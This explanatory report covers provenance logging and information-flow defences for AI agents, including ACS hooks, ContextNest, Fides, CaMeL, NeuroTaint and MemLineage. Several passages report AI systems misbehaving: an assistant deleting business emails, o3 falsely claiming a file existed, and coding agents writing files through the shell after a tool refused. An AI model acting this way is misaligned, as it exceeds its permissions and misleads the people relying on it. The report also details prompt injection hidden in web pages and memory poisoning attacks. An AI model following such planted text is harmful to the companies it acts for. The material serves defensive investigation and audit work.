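The version field is more useful for documents with numbered editions, such as policies, than for most web pages. Sulpovar and colleagues imagine a procurement agent that approves a vendor under an outdated risk policy because the old policy and its replacement were in the same search index. An entry that gave only the title "risk policy" would look correct to an auditor, who would need the version number to see the mistake.

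The "Requested by" field often has to identify both an account and a person. GitLab's *Audit AI events* describes how the software development platform logs events from its own agents. By default, the log lists a service account as the author of each event and records the person who started the session in separate fields. If the session uses that person's own access token, the log lists the person as the author and omits the separate fields.

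### What the two hashes can show

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns content of any length into a 256-bit number, called a hash. The same content always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different pieces of content with the same hash.

The record for page B contains two hashes, one of the page's raw bytes and one of the portion of the converted text that the model received. These hashes differ for every ordinary web page because the raw bytes include formatting code that the conversion software removes, so a difference between them doesn't indicate hidden text.

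The hashes are useful for checking copies. If the review site hands over an old copy x′ and H(x′) = H(x), then x′ is what the agent's software fetched. The investigator can run the same converter on it, keep the first 8,000 characters, and compute the hash again:

H(first 8,000 characters of f(x′)) = H(p)

If this holds, the recorded conversion accounts for the text in the context. Otherwise, other software changed the text before it reached the context, or the record lists the wrong converter or settings.

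Neither check shows what was invisible to people. To find that, the investigator has to look for passages that appear in p but not in v, the text a person could see on the page, such as the line telling agents to order from supplier B. The checkpoint has to store v itself, because H(v) would differ from H(p) even if the only difference was an extra space, and the hash wouldn't show which line was hidden.

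The checkpoint also has to capture the page as it appears at the time of ingestion. The raw bytes of a web page usually refer to styling, scripts and fonts at other addresses, and any of these may change. Opening the stored bytes a year later could reveal a line that was hidden at ingestion or hide one that was visible.

Cloaking makes this harder. If the server sent the agent a special page, a screenshot shows how that page would have looked to a person, but people may never have received it. To find out what people received, the company would need to fetch the address again at about the same time, using an ordinary browser on a different network.

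Even with good copies, the comparison only produces a list of passages to review, because many legitimate pages contain text that isn't visible at first, such as closed menus and image descriptions for screen readers.

### The Agent Control Standard

If developers built such a checkpoint separately for every agent, a company that uses several agent products would get several incompatible records. The Agent Control Standard (ACS) is an attempt at a common interface. According to Forkast, the security company Zenity originally developed it, and in September 2026 it came under OWASP, an organisation known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* presents the standard as part of the organisation's GenAI Security Project. No single company owns or controls the specification, according to the launch announcement on Business Wire.

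*Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) describes version 0.1.0 of the standard, released on 27 May 2026. Fogel works for Pillar Security, which is a founding contributor to the standard and sells controls of this kind. The standard relies on hooks, the places where agent software calls outside code at a set event. At each hook, the software sends a description of the event to a separate program called a Guardian Agent and waits for its decision. There are hooks for the start and end of a session, user messages, tool calls, knowledge retrieval, reading and writing memory, starting a subagent, and sending a response.

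The Guardian Agent can permit, deny, modify, ask about or defer an action. For page B, "modify" might mean removing the hidden line, and "ask" might mean showing the page to a purchasing officer. If the agent modifies the text, the record needs to include the versions from before and after the change.

A checkpoint needs a hook that runs after the content arrives and before the next call to the model. Fogel describes hooks as running before an action, but a hook that runs before the fetch can examine only page B's address, because the page hasn't arrived yet.

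OWASP has also published an Agent Observability Standard (AOS), which shares so much structure and vocabulary with ACS that one is probably based on the other. The AOS documentation describes individual hooks in more detail, though they may work differently in ACS. OWASP's *Supported hooks* includes hooks for completed tool calls and for retrieved knowledge and memory. These are the right places to record incoming content.

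At the AOS hook for knowledge retrieval, a Guardian Agent can block a retrieval but can't modify it, according to the list in OWASP's *Agent Observability Standard*, which OWASP marks as unfinished. If page B were in the company's knowledge base, the Guardian Agent couldn't remove just the hidden line, so it would have to reject the retrieval or let the line through.

In the Joch documentation, which follows AOS, a hook message contains the content of the event and the agent's stated reason, and identifies the agent, session, turn, step and time. Joch also logs every decision with the inputs and policy version behind it. These fields cover the run, time and decision for page B well. The common part of the message has no field for a content hash or the conversion software, so a company that wanted to record these would have to add them.

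For long-term logs, both standards build on OpenTelemetry, a widely used format for recording what software does. OWASP's *AOS tracing with Open Telemetry* recommends recording the query, keywords and results of each knowledge retrieval, and adds that sensitive data may need hashing, truncation or redaction. Truncation is a particular problem for an ingestion record, because a hidden line near the end of a long page would be missing from the log but still in the agent's context.

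An agent can comply with ACS without recording any of this history. Fogel explains that every deployment must implement a small core and can add optional layers, called profiles, for observability, a live list of the agent's components, data lineage (another name for provenance), and signatures that should withstand quantum computers. A company that buys an "ACS-compliant" agent should therefore ask which profiles are switched on.

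The standard is also young. A roadmap in Agent Control Standard, a public copy of the project's files, leaves some of the work on denying and modifying events to a later version. The deferred work includes changes to MCP, through which many agents receive their tools and much of their outside content.

### Microsoft's Agent Control Specification

Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* has the same initials but is a different specification. It describes a policy engine, software that receives information about an agent's current step and returns a verdict. It is part of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and was in public preview when Microsoft documented it. Below, "ACS" always means the OWASP standard.

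The agent's software calls Microsoft's engine at up to eight points, from startup to shutdown. Two of them matter for ingestion. The first is after a tool returns its result, when the engine can inspect page B before the page enters the context. The second is just before each call to the model, when the engine receives the full context. A company that wanted to establish exposure could use the second to log which parts of which resources the context contained.

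The engine returns one of five verdicts: allow, warn, deny, escalate to a person, or transform, which replaces the content with a changed version. If the engine fails, it returns "deny", so an error can't let an unchecked page through as long as the agent's software obeys the verdict.

The engine can also base a verdict on where earlier content came from. In Microsoft's example, an agent has permission to post on Slack. Posting a meeting summary is harmless, but the permission becomes risky once the agent has read a confidential document. To detect this, the agent's software labels content by source and passes the labels to the engine, and the company sets each tool's clearance. For the purchasing agent, a policy could require a person to approve any order placed while the context contains text labelled "public web".

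The engine stores nothing between calls. At step 5, it has no record that the agent read page B at step 2 unless the agent's software includes this in the call. The agent's software must therefore do all the source tracking, and if it loses a label, the engine returns a wrong verdict without raising an error. Losing labels, or spreading them to too much of the context, is a particular problem with summaries and memory.

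The engine always gives the same verdict for the same policy and input, including the results of any outside detectors. If the company saved the policy and input, an investigator could rerun the check on page B to confirm why the engine let it in. They could also test whether a stricter policy would have stopped the page.

However, the engine's standard log doesn't contain that input. By default, it records items such as the decision, the reason code, the policy and how long the check took, and leaves out prompts, tool arguments, model output, secrets and personal data. For page B, it would show that a check ran after the fetch and returned "allow", but not the hidden line. Policies can add evidence fields to a verdict, which appear in the log, so a company could probably put the two content hashes there and keep the page in a more restricted store.

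### ContextNest

ContextNest instead manages documents before any agent reads them, so that the record of a reading can be short. PromptOwl, the company where Sulpovar works, maintains the software. Documents sit in a collection called a vault. Each has an author, a status and a numbered history, and agents can normally read only published versions. In vaults with an approval process, someone other than the author has to approve a change before it is published.

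Each version has a content hash and a chain hash, which also covers the history before it. In simplified form, the chain hash of version n is

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, kₙ, n, eₙ, tₙ)

where kₙ is the content hash, eₙ the editor and tₙ the time of the edit. If somebody alters an old version, its hash no longer matches, and neither do the hashes of all later versions. A later section discusses when this protection works.

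To save space, ContextNest stores the full text of only version 1 and, by default, every tenth version. For the others, it stores the changes from the previous version, and the content hash covers those changes instead of the document's full text. An investigator who finds policy D in an old context therefore can't rely on hashing the text and looking up the result. They have to rebuild each candidate version from the nearest full copy and compare the texts.

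When an agent opens a document, ContextNest writes an entry to an audit trace. The entry records the document's address, version and author, the time of the last edit, the time of access, and the number of the current "checkpoint". In ContextNest, a checkpoint is a snapshot of which version of every document was current after a publication. With that number, an auditor can reconstruct the vault as it was when the agent read policy D, including documents the agent could have read but didn't.

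An agent can also request a single section of a long document, and the trace then records which section it received. The vault already contains the text, so this record identifies the exact portion without a separate copy. The trace records only what ContextNest returned, so the agent's software still has to log whether it shortened the section before adding it to the context.

Sulpovar and colleagues tested the value of version control with 30 queries on a collection that contained outdated documents. When ContextNest selected the documents, 97% of the answers passed, compared with 90–93% for keyword search, and the input was about a third as long. If each query counted once, the accuracy gap is one or two answers, so the shorter input is the clearer result. The test measured answer quality, but not whether the audit trace helped anyone investigate a mistake.

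Live data is harder to handle because it has no published version. In ContextNest, a document called a source node can contain instructions for fetching such data, such as current prices from a supplier's server. The trace then records the tools and server the agent used, a hash of the result, the duration, and whether the result came from a cache. The agent uses the result during the session, but by default ContextNest doesn't save it in the vault as a document.

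Sulpovar and colleagues acknowledge that if the supplier changes its prices, an auditor has the hash of a price list that no longer exists. So they added a "staged" state, in which ContextNest keeps the result with its source, time, hash and session. Other sessions can't normally read it. Staging is on by default in vaults with an approval process and off in others.

By default, ContextNest deletes staged content after 30 days and keeps only the hash as a marker, unless a responsible person has pinned the content or turned it into a permanent document. The researchers write that an auditor could use staged content to reconstruct what an agent had read six months earlier, but this works only if someone preserved the content within those 30 days. A company that expects to discover bad orders at its annual audit would need to change the retention setting on the first day.

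### Keeping a full copy or only a hash

A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, however long the content is. A two-megabyte web page is more than 60,000 times as large. Hashes also reveal much less than copies, though they are not perfectly private. Someone who suspects that an agent read a particular letter can hash the letter and compare the result with the recorded hash. Short content, such as a salary figure, is easy to find by hashing guesses.

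A hash is enough when someone else keeps the content and will provide it. In Reilly's proposal, a site owner who has kept their old pages can compare them with the hashes in a crawler's record and dispute any that don't match. A hash is also enough under policy D, because the purchasing company has every version in its own vault.

After the order, whoever controls page B can delete the hidden instruction to order from supplier B. The address will then return a harmless page with a different hash. The investigator can tell that the page has changed but not how, and even the change is weak evidence because a new advertisement or date would also alter the hash. Only a copy of the earlier version can show that it contained the instruction.

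But storing a copy creates problems. If an agent reads emails, the store will fill with private messages from people who never agreed to have them kept. A stored web page is also a copy of someone else's work, and some site owners would object, since they already use injections to protect their content from reuse. Reilly's record has an optional field for how long the operator intends to keep a page, but he takes no position on whether keeping it is legal. A stored injection can also take effect again if an investigator uses an AI agent to read the log.

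GitLab's default settings favoured storing less. GitLab can record the activity of its Duo agents, but when it documented the feature, then in beta, storage was off by default. An administrator had to turn it on to save the agents' sessions to the database. Companies could send the events elsewhere in real time without turning storage on. Customers who ran their own servers and AI gateway also had to set the gateway to forward events, or the dashboard stayed empty.

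Even with storage on, some of GitLab's automated workflows keep only metadata, such as the time, the model and the tool names, and omit prompts, responses and tool content. If the purchasing agent worked this way, an investigator would learn that it had used a browser tool at 09:14 but would have no evidence of what page B contained.

A company can record different resources in different ways. It can keep full copies of public web pages, where the risk of hidden instructions is high and privacy is less of a concern, and record only versions and hashes for documents it already holds. It can put copies of emails in a store that few people can open. It can also delete the copies after a fixed period and keep the hashes. If several runs read exactly the same page, one copy is enough, because all the records can refer to it by its hash.

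The retention period should depend on how long it takes to discover mistakes. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage rules. They recommend that developers generally do something similar, setting a default period and extending it when an incident needs investigation. They also suggest longer storage from the start for agents in riskier settings, such as agents that make purchases through a user's account.

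### What investigators need

Ezell and colleagues derived their list of what investigators need from the possible causes of an incident. They distinguish problems in the system itself, such as poor training data or a faulty filter, from problems in its surroundings, such as a web page containing a prompt injection. They also include errors in how the agent handled its task, such as overlooking an important input.

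Ezell and colleagues illustrate the list with EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private information without any action by the user. They could tell from public information that an attacker's email had reached the model and that Copilot's filters hadn't stopped it, but not whether the model had mistaken the instructions for a request from the user or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway.

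They argue that to settle this, investigators would need the email Copilot ingested, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's written reasoning. The investigators would also need documentation of Copilot's defences against injections and of how Microsoft changed them afterwards.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete inputs and outputs for the model and every other component, including filters and the code that prepares text. Each log should include a time, anonymous identifiers for the user and session, location data, and an identifier for the component. Separate logs for each component let an investigator follow page B from the fetch to the context and find where something went wrong. Public incident reports can contain redacted logs, as long as investigators can request the full versions.

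An ingestion record covers only part of this list. According to the researchers' table, external content such as web pages helps identify causes in the agent's surroundings, but not causes in the system or the agent's own errors. The conversion, inspection and decision fields add some evidence about the system. To examine the agent's own errors, an investigator needs the model's outputs and written reasoning.

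Investigators may also want to rerun the incident. They would need the complete input to the model at step 5, the exact model version, and settings such as the temperature and random seed, which affect how the model chooses among possible outputs. They would also need the state of the tools, such as what was already in the shopping cart. A newer version of the model might ignore the hidden line on page B and order from another supplier, but that wouldn't show that the old version had ignored it.

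## Following content through summaries, memory and other agents

An ingestion record describes page B as it entered the context, but an agent rarely keeps text unchanged. It summarises what it reads, saves notes for later sessions and sends messages to other agents. The new text usually doesn't identify its source, so an investigator can find page B in one agent's log and a strange order in another's without being able to connect them.

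Suppose the purchasing company splits the work between a research agent and an ordering agent. The research agent reads supplier page A, review page B, price list C and company policy D, writes a summary, and saves a short note to a memory that all the company's agents share. Three weeks later, somebody asks the ordering agent for ten laptops. The ordering agent has never opened page B, but it finds the note and orders from supplier B.

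| Text | Where it appears | Author in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden line telling AI agents to order from supplier B | Review page B | Unknown, public web |
| "Reviewers recommend supplier B for business laptops" | Summary | Research agent |
| "Preferred laptop supplier: B" | Shared memory | Research agent |
| Order for ten laptops from supplier B | Order form | Ordering agent |

Here, the ordering agent's checkpoint may be of little help even if it works perfectly. It records the note, its hash, and its author, which is one of the company's own agents. A search of this log for page B returns nothing, and an injection detector is unlikely to flag the note because it only states a preference.

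The note may also be sound. Price list C might have shown that supplier B was cheapest, and the research agent might have ignored the hidden line. To find out, an investigator has to know what went into the note.

### Provenance as a graph

A provenance graph records such connections. In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published PROV, a general model for these graphs. In PROV, an entity is a thing with a history, such as page B or the note. An activity, such as a call to the model, happens over time and uses or produces entities. A derivation links an entity to an earlier one used to make it.

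In the example, one model call used A, B, C and D and produced the summary. Another used the summary and produced the note, and a third used the note and produced the order. An investigator can follow the links backwards:

order ← note ← summary ← A, B, C, D

This works only if both agents' logs use the same identifier for the note. Otherwise, a reviewer can't trace the note's text back to a source or tell whether the research agent made it up.

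The harness can record with certainty that the model call used all four resources, because they were in the context. That doesn't show that the summary derives from each of them, since the model may have taken nothing from page A. If software links every output to everything in the context, it won't miss the true source, but after 200 pages it will list 200 possible sources for every sentence. Adding links only where there is evidence gives a shorter list but misses some true sources.

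An output can also derive from content that doesn't support it. Wang and colleagues keep two views of the same graph, one showing how the run happened and one showing which evidence supports which claim. They point out that a false memory entry can cause an action without supporting anything. Similarly, page B's hidden line could have produced the sentence "Reviewers recommend supplier B" even though no reviewer did. Very different runs can also have the same support view, so the citations under an agent's answer don't show how the agent reached it.

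### Trust labels that spread

A company that wants to stop bad orders as well as explain them can attach a trust label to each entity and compute each new text's label from those of its inputs. This is a form of information-flow control, a security technique from the 1970s. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents.

Under their rule, an output takes the least trusted label among its inputs. If trusted is 0 and untrusted is 1, the label ℓ of an output is

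ℓ(output) = max(ℓ(input₁), …, ℓ(inputₙ))

For a model call, the inputs are everything in the context, because there is no precise way to trace labels through the model. If the research agent reads its four resources in order, the labels develop like this:

| Newest item in the context | Its label | Label of whatever the model writes next |
|---|---|---|
| The company's request | Trusted | Trusted |
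| Supplier page A | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| Review page B | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| Price list C | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| Company policy D | Trusted | Untrusted |

The context becomes untrusted when the agent reads page A, before it has seen the hidden line, and stays untrusted after the agent reads the company's own policy D. Even a sentence the model copies word for word from policy D is now untrusted.

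The summary is untrusted, so the note is too, and the ordering agent's context becomes untrusted when the agent retrieves the note. If the company forbids orders from an untrusted context, the harness blocks the purchase without anyone having to detect the injection or compare texts. But the harness would also block every legitimate order based on outside information.

A label can hold more than one bit. Costa and colleagues describe a version that lists everyone who could have written the data, and an output's label combines the lists of its inputs. The note's label would then list both suppliers, the unknown author of page B and the company. This is more useful to an investigator, but the list grows as content from more sources is combined.

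Security researchers call this spread "label creep." Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured it in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* by simulating several agents without a language model. They generated 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls each, marked some calls as sources of sensitive data, and counted the share of calls that introduced the sensitive label or ran under it. Their labels mark secrecy rather than trust, but spread by the same rule.

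Labels spread less when agents could talk to each other directly than when messages passed through a central agent. With four sensitive calls per task, the share of affected calls was about 5 percentage points higher with a central agent. Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents also helped, as did using more agents, though that created many more connections to monitor. No arrangement prevented the loss. If the purchasing company uses a separate ordering agent, that agent stays trusted only until it reads its first note from the research agent, and the research agent is there to write those notes.

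Some systems relax the rule or reduce its consequences. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and others that finds a smaller part of the context that yields a similar response, then has the model rewrite the response from that part alone. If a summary of policy D comes out much the same without pages A and B or list C, the new version can keep the trusted label. *APPA* (2026) keeps the labels strict, but when a policy blocks an action, its software searches for a permitted way to continue.

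### CaMeL

A more drastic solution is to decide what to do before reading anything untrusted. CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, takes this approach. According to *Agent-Sentry* (2026), it works out from the user's request which actions the task needs and which results each one uses. It then holds the agent to that plan, using two language models and checks on what each value may be used for.

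For the laptop purchase, the plan could be a short program that extracts the prices from list C, finds the cheapest supplier, and orders from it. The model that writes the program never sees page B, so the hidden line can't add a step or switch to another tool. The software also tracks each value separately instead of labelling the whole context. An investigator could see that the supplier's name in the order came from list C and that page B contributed nothing to it.

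A forged price in list C would still work, because the plan is to buy the cheapest. A policy could forbid the supplier field from depending on outside data, but then the agent couldn't compare suppliers. Page B could have a similar effect if the plan included a step such as "extract the reviewer's recommendation".

A fixed plan also suits some tasks much better than others. An agent following an installation guide can't know the steps until it has read the guide. *Agent-Sentry* cites the AgentDyn benchmark, in which CaMeL had 0% usefulness on open-ended tasks, and adds that CaMeL's developers acknowledge substantial overhead from repeated model calls. *Agent-Sentry* presents a competing system, and open-ended tasks are the worst case for a plan made in advance, so the 0% is weak evidence of how CaMeL would handle a routine purchase.

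### Fides

Fides, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model revise its plan as it goes but hides untrusted content from it. When a tool returns text that would lower the context's label, the software stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, so the context stays trusted. The model can use the name in a later tool call, and the software fills in the text when the call runs.

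When the model needs information from a variable, it can open the variable, which makes the context untrusted, or send a question to a separate model that has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable. The design also lets the software restrict answers to yes or no, or to a fixed list of options. A company might decide that the main model can safely read such an answer because it can't contain a command.

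Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against a policy. Under one basic policy, an action with real consequences may go ahead only if the choice of tool and its arguments are all trusted. A company can relax this for individual fields, for example by requiring a trusted recipient for a message but allowing untrusted text in its body.

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 36 injection tasks. The table shows their results with GPT-4o, after they removed attacks that the benchmark had wrongly counted as successful. The last four columns show the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

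| Agent | Successful injections | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Fides, no policy checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| Fides with policy checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four environments, label creep cut the basic agent's task completion from 84% without checks to 42% with them. Fides completed 50% with checks. Its lead over the basic agent grew to 16 points with OpenAI's o1, which handled the variables better. Both models date from 2024, so the drop might be smaller with current ones.

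Fides should refuse some of the lost tasks under its policies. Many banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and the software can't distinguish a genuine bill from a planted one.

AgentDojo has no trust labels, so Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The zeros in the table therefore show that the checks work when the labels are right, but a company would have to label its data without knowing where the attacks will be.

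Fides also allows some kinds of influence by design. An instruction in an email could make the separate model write an empty summary, which Fides would then send to the right person. The formal guarantee covers the direct flow of data, but not how data affects the choice and order of tool calls. In the purchasing example, a false price could pass through any field that the policy opens to untrusted content. Restricting the separate model to a fixed list of answers wouldn't help much either, because the hidden line on page B could still change the choice of supplier from "A" to "B" without passing on a command.

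### NeuroTaint

CaMeL and Fides restrict what the agent does, which leaves some tasks unfinished. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which examines the log after the run. Because it blocks nothing, it doesn't make the agent less useful, but it also can't stop an order.

The company first lists its sources, such as web searches and emails, and its sinks, which are actions that could do damage. When an agent saves a note, NeuroTaint stores the source labels with the note. When a later session retrieves the note, NeuroTaint restores the labels. This is the link missing from the ordering agent's log. Restoring a label doesn't count as a finding, though. NeuroTaint reports a flow only if it finds further evidence at the sink, which it looks for in stages:

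1. It adds a unique marker to incoming text where it can, and checks whether the marker appears in the action.
2. It looks for words that the source and the action share.
3. It compares their meaning, using numerical representations of the two texts.
4. It repeats this comparison with small pieces of the source, because one planted sentence hardly affects the overall meaning of a long page.
5. If none of this finds a match, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have acted had the source contained something neutral.

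The last stage matters when a page changes which action the agent takes but none of the page's words appear in that action. The judge only predicts what the agent would have done without the input, and NeuroTaint accepts the judge's confidence score as given. Removing the input and rerunning the agent would provide stronger evidence.

The marker changes the page, so the checkpoint has to record the text with the marker, since that is what the model received. If a harness later cuts page B to 8,000 characters, it may also cut off a marker at the end.

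Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own benchmark of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, outside content is meant to reach or influence the sink. With GPT-4.1 mini as the agent's model, 92.1% of the flows NeuroTaint reported were real, and it found 93.5% of the real ones. Fides did hardly better than guessing, with figures of 50.5% and 54.0%.

The comparison is biased toward NeuroTaint because TaintBench consists of the kinds of flow NeuroTaint was designed to find, whereas Fides was designed to block actions and was used here as a detector. Fides flagged nothing in four of the frameworks. On two existing benchmarks, which label unsafe actions instead of flows, the two systems scored almost the same. Neither *Ghost in the Agent* nor the Fides paper had been peer-reviewed when Wang and colleagues compiled their survey.

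NeuroTaint missed 13 flows, seven of them after the agent had reworded the content several times. In scenarios built on Mem0, a memory system for agents, it found seven out of ten flows. Most of its 16 false alarms involved an action on the same topic as an untrusted page, or facts the model could have produced without reading the page. An order that names supplier B could cause such a false alarm, because review page B and price list C both mention the supplier.

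NeuroTaint found only 54.7% of the flows when Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agents. Part of the drop came from the agent sometimes refusing the attack before reaching the sink. The benchmark still counted those scenarios as positive, so the misses include flows that never happened.

NeuroTaint cannot distinguish a forged price from a genuine one. It could correctly report that the order depended on list C, but the investigator would still have to check the list.

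### LMLineage

A tool can also start from each sentence the agent writes and look for its source. Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *LMLineage*, do this with a separate service that needs no access to the model's internals. For each output sentence, it searches every document in the input for the passage that fits best. The score of a passage is

average word match × √(length of the passage)

where the average runs over the words of the output sentence, each paired with the most similar word in the passage. The service then compares the meaning of the whole sentence with the best passage from each document and picks the closest. If the similarity is 0.7, the sentence gets 70% of its confidence from that document, and the service assigns the other 30% to the model's own knowledge.

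The confidence shrinks when the agent reuses its own text. Suppose the sentence "Reviewers recommend supplier B" is traced to page B with a confidence of 0.7, and the saved note has a similarity of 0.8 to that sentence. The note is then traced to page B with a confidence of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. These numbers measure resemblance and shouldn't be read as probabilities.

Hou and colleagues tested the method on answers to ten Chinese questions, labelling 71 sentences with a language model's help. They also had three other models answer the questions. The method chose the right kind of source (the user's request, the web or the model's own knowledge) for 66–79% of the sentences. Comparing each output sentence with every input sentence did worse, at 41–57%, because a web page with thousands of sentences tends to contain a close match by chance. When the researchers joined the cases into longer sessions,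 the method scored 55–63%.

This is modest for a choice between three categories, and finding the exact page is harder. The confidence scores don't make up for it, because the researchers report that they don't help identify which source a sentence came from, although the paper's abstract calls them calibrated.

Hou and colleagues want to show which inputs caused which outputs, but their method, LMLineage, finds inputs that resemble the outputs. The hidden line could have caused the recommendation in the summary even if the recommendation's wording came from a genuine sentence on supplier page A. LMLineage would then trace the recommendation to page A with high confidence.

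### What compaction removes

Compaction replaces earlier parts of a long context with a shorter summary. Like any summary, it can make it harder to tell which source the text came from. It can also drop content that the agent still needs, which then affects what the agent does next.

Suppose company policy D requires a manager's approval for orders of more than five laptops. The agent reads the policy at step 4. At step 20, the harness compacts the context into a short summary, which records that the agent has compared the suppliers, that B is cheapest, and that the next task is to order ten laptops. The summary leaves out the approval rule, so the agent orders the laptops without asking.

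No text in the context caused this mistake, so an investigator looking for a suspicious page won't find one. The ingestion log may even mislead them, because it shows that the agent read policy D, which suggests that the agent knew the rule and broke it. To avoid this, the software has to record each compaction as a separate event, with the full text before and after. Comparing the two would show that the rule disappeared at step 20.

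Hou and colleagues mention a publicly reported incident in which an AI assistant with access to a mailbox deleted business emails after compaction had removed the instruction not to delete anything. They give no reference for the incident.

One proposal is to use LMLineage to compact context more selectively. If no sentence in the last two turns draws on a document, the software replaces that document with one or two sentences and leaves everything else alone, including the user's instructions. In ten artificial sessions that changed topic halfway, it found the outdated document three times and never replaced the wrong one. In the other seven, it wrongly attributed sentences that drew on the document to the user's question, so it never detected that the agent had stopped using the document.

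This method could be risky for rules. An agent that obeys policy D may never write anything that resembles it, so the software could treat the policy as unused and compact it while the agent is still following it. The exemption for user instructions doesn't cover policy D, because the agent fetched it as a document.

Spreading trust labels creates another problem. If the harness compacts policy D together with page B, the summary is untrusted under the strict rule. Even if the approval rule survives in the summary, it has the same untrusted label as the hidden line. A harness can avoid both problems by keeping policies out of compaction and reinserting the original text afterwards.

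### Poisoned memory

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) lists several published attacks on agent memory. AgentPoison plants entries that the agent retrieves when a query contains a trigger, MINJA inserts entries through normal-looking queries, and MemoryGraft adds false records of past experience.

In their hardest test, which resembles the story of the note, the attacker publishes a web page rather than writing to the agent's memory. The page contains no explicit command but is worded to slant any summary of it in a particular direction. The agent reads the page, summarises it and saves the result, perhaps several times over. Later, the agent retrieves the last entry while answering an unrelated question and takes a harmful action. Digital signatures don't help, because the agent wrote the entry itself.

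MemLineage stores each entry with a signature, hashes of the source and the context, and a list of the earlier entries behind it, called parents. Each parent p of a new entry c has a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1, an estimate of how much it contributed. The new entry takes the least trusted label among the parents whose weight exceeds a threshold τ:

ℓ(c) = max ℓ(p), over all parents p with w(p, c) > τ

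If every parent has weight 1 and the threshold τ is below 1, this is the same as the strict rule. Using estimated weights with a higher threshold reduces label creep but can lose the untrusted label. Ouyang and Hou simulated a judge whose weights fell by 30% with each rewriting, giving 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.30, the untrusted label survives four rewritings and disappears at the fifth. They conclude that a system that allows five steps needs a threshold of 0.10 or less.

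If no parent exceeds the threshold, MemLineage labels the entry trusted. This default is permissive from a security standpoint, although Ouyang and Hou call it conservative. They acknowledge that an attacker who can push every weight below the threshold defeats the rule locally, and that a company can reverse the default if it accepts more false alarms.

In scripted tests without a real model, all three types of attack succeeded against an undefended memory. Signatures alone stopped one type, and MemLineage stopped all three. A further test used a real model on six banking cases. In a deliberately vulnerable set-up, all six attacks succeeded without MemLineage and none succeeded with it. In the normal set-up, only one succeeded even without a defence. These tests show that the mechanism works as designed, but they don't measure how often anyone poisons agent memories in practice.

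A false record can also spread without an attacker. In the AI Village, o3 falsely claimed that a contact list existed, which led to a request that prompted Claude Sonnet to create an empty file. The agents then took the file as proof that the list existed. A provenance graph would have linked the file to the request and the request to o3's claim, showing that the file existed only because of the claim.

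## Whether the record is complete and unaltered

Provenance graphs and trust labels both start from the ingestion record. If the checkpoint never recorded review page B, or somebody later deleted the entry, an investigator can trace the laptop order back to the summary and its other sources but not to page B.

An investigator therefore has to ask whether the checkpoint recorded everything the agent read, and whether anyone has changed the log since. A log can pass every test for alteration and still have no entry for page B. Completeness depends mostly on where the checkpoint is, while an investigator's ability to detect changes depends on who else holds evidence of the log's earlier contents.

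### Where to put the checkpoint

A company can put a checkpoint in the agent's software, on the network, or in the operating system of the machine the agent runs on.

A checkpoint in the agent's software is a hook that runs when a tool returns its result, like some hooks in the Agent Control Standard. It can record the text after conversion and cutting, exactly as the harness will insert it. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) added recording hooks to two open-source harnesses, Hermes and OpenClaw. The hooks recorded tool calls on the path that all the tools share, which avoided having to modify each tool.

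If the company attaches its checkpoint to individual tools, the agent can bypass it by using a different tool. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) and found that access checks were attached to individual tools. When the file tool refused to write a file, the agent could still write it through the shell. An agent should be able to read a file through the shell in the same way, bypassing a checkpoint on the file tool.

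A hook on the shell tool only partly closes this gap, because it records only the command and its output. If the agent runs a script that reads 40 saved supplier pages and prints "Best value: supplier B", the hook records that line, which is all that entered the context, but not the 40 pages. Hua and colleagues report a similar limit in their system, which can require a user's approval for an exact shell command but can't check what the command did.

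Searches that run on the model provider's servers are even harder to record. The harness sends the context to the provider, the provider's software adds search results to the model's input, and the harness receives the finished answer, perhaps with some links. Because no tool on the company's side handles the pages, a hook can record only what the provider returns.

A network proxy is a server that relays traffic between the agent's machine and the internet. It can record downloads by any program, so its log includes pages fetched with a shell command as well as those fetched by the browser tool. But most web traffic is encrypted, and unless the company sets up the proxy to decrypt it, the log shows little more than which sites the agent contacted. The proxy also misses local files and cached pages, because opening them doesn't send a network request.

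Even a proxy that decrypts everything can't show that a page reached the context. In the earlier example, the server sent all of page B and the harness inserted only the first 8,000 characters of its text. The proxy's entry would be the same if the harness had inserted the whole page or thrown it away. Browsers also download many files that no model receives, such as fonts and advertising scripts.

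The context itself travels over the connection between the harness and the model provider, so a proxy there can record what the harness sent at step 5, including screenshots and text from local files. The recording may not show where the text came from, so an investigator would find the words of page B but perhaps not its address. The recording may also be incomplete, since some providers store the earlier conversation and let the harness send only what is new.

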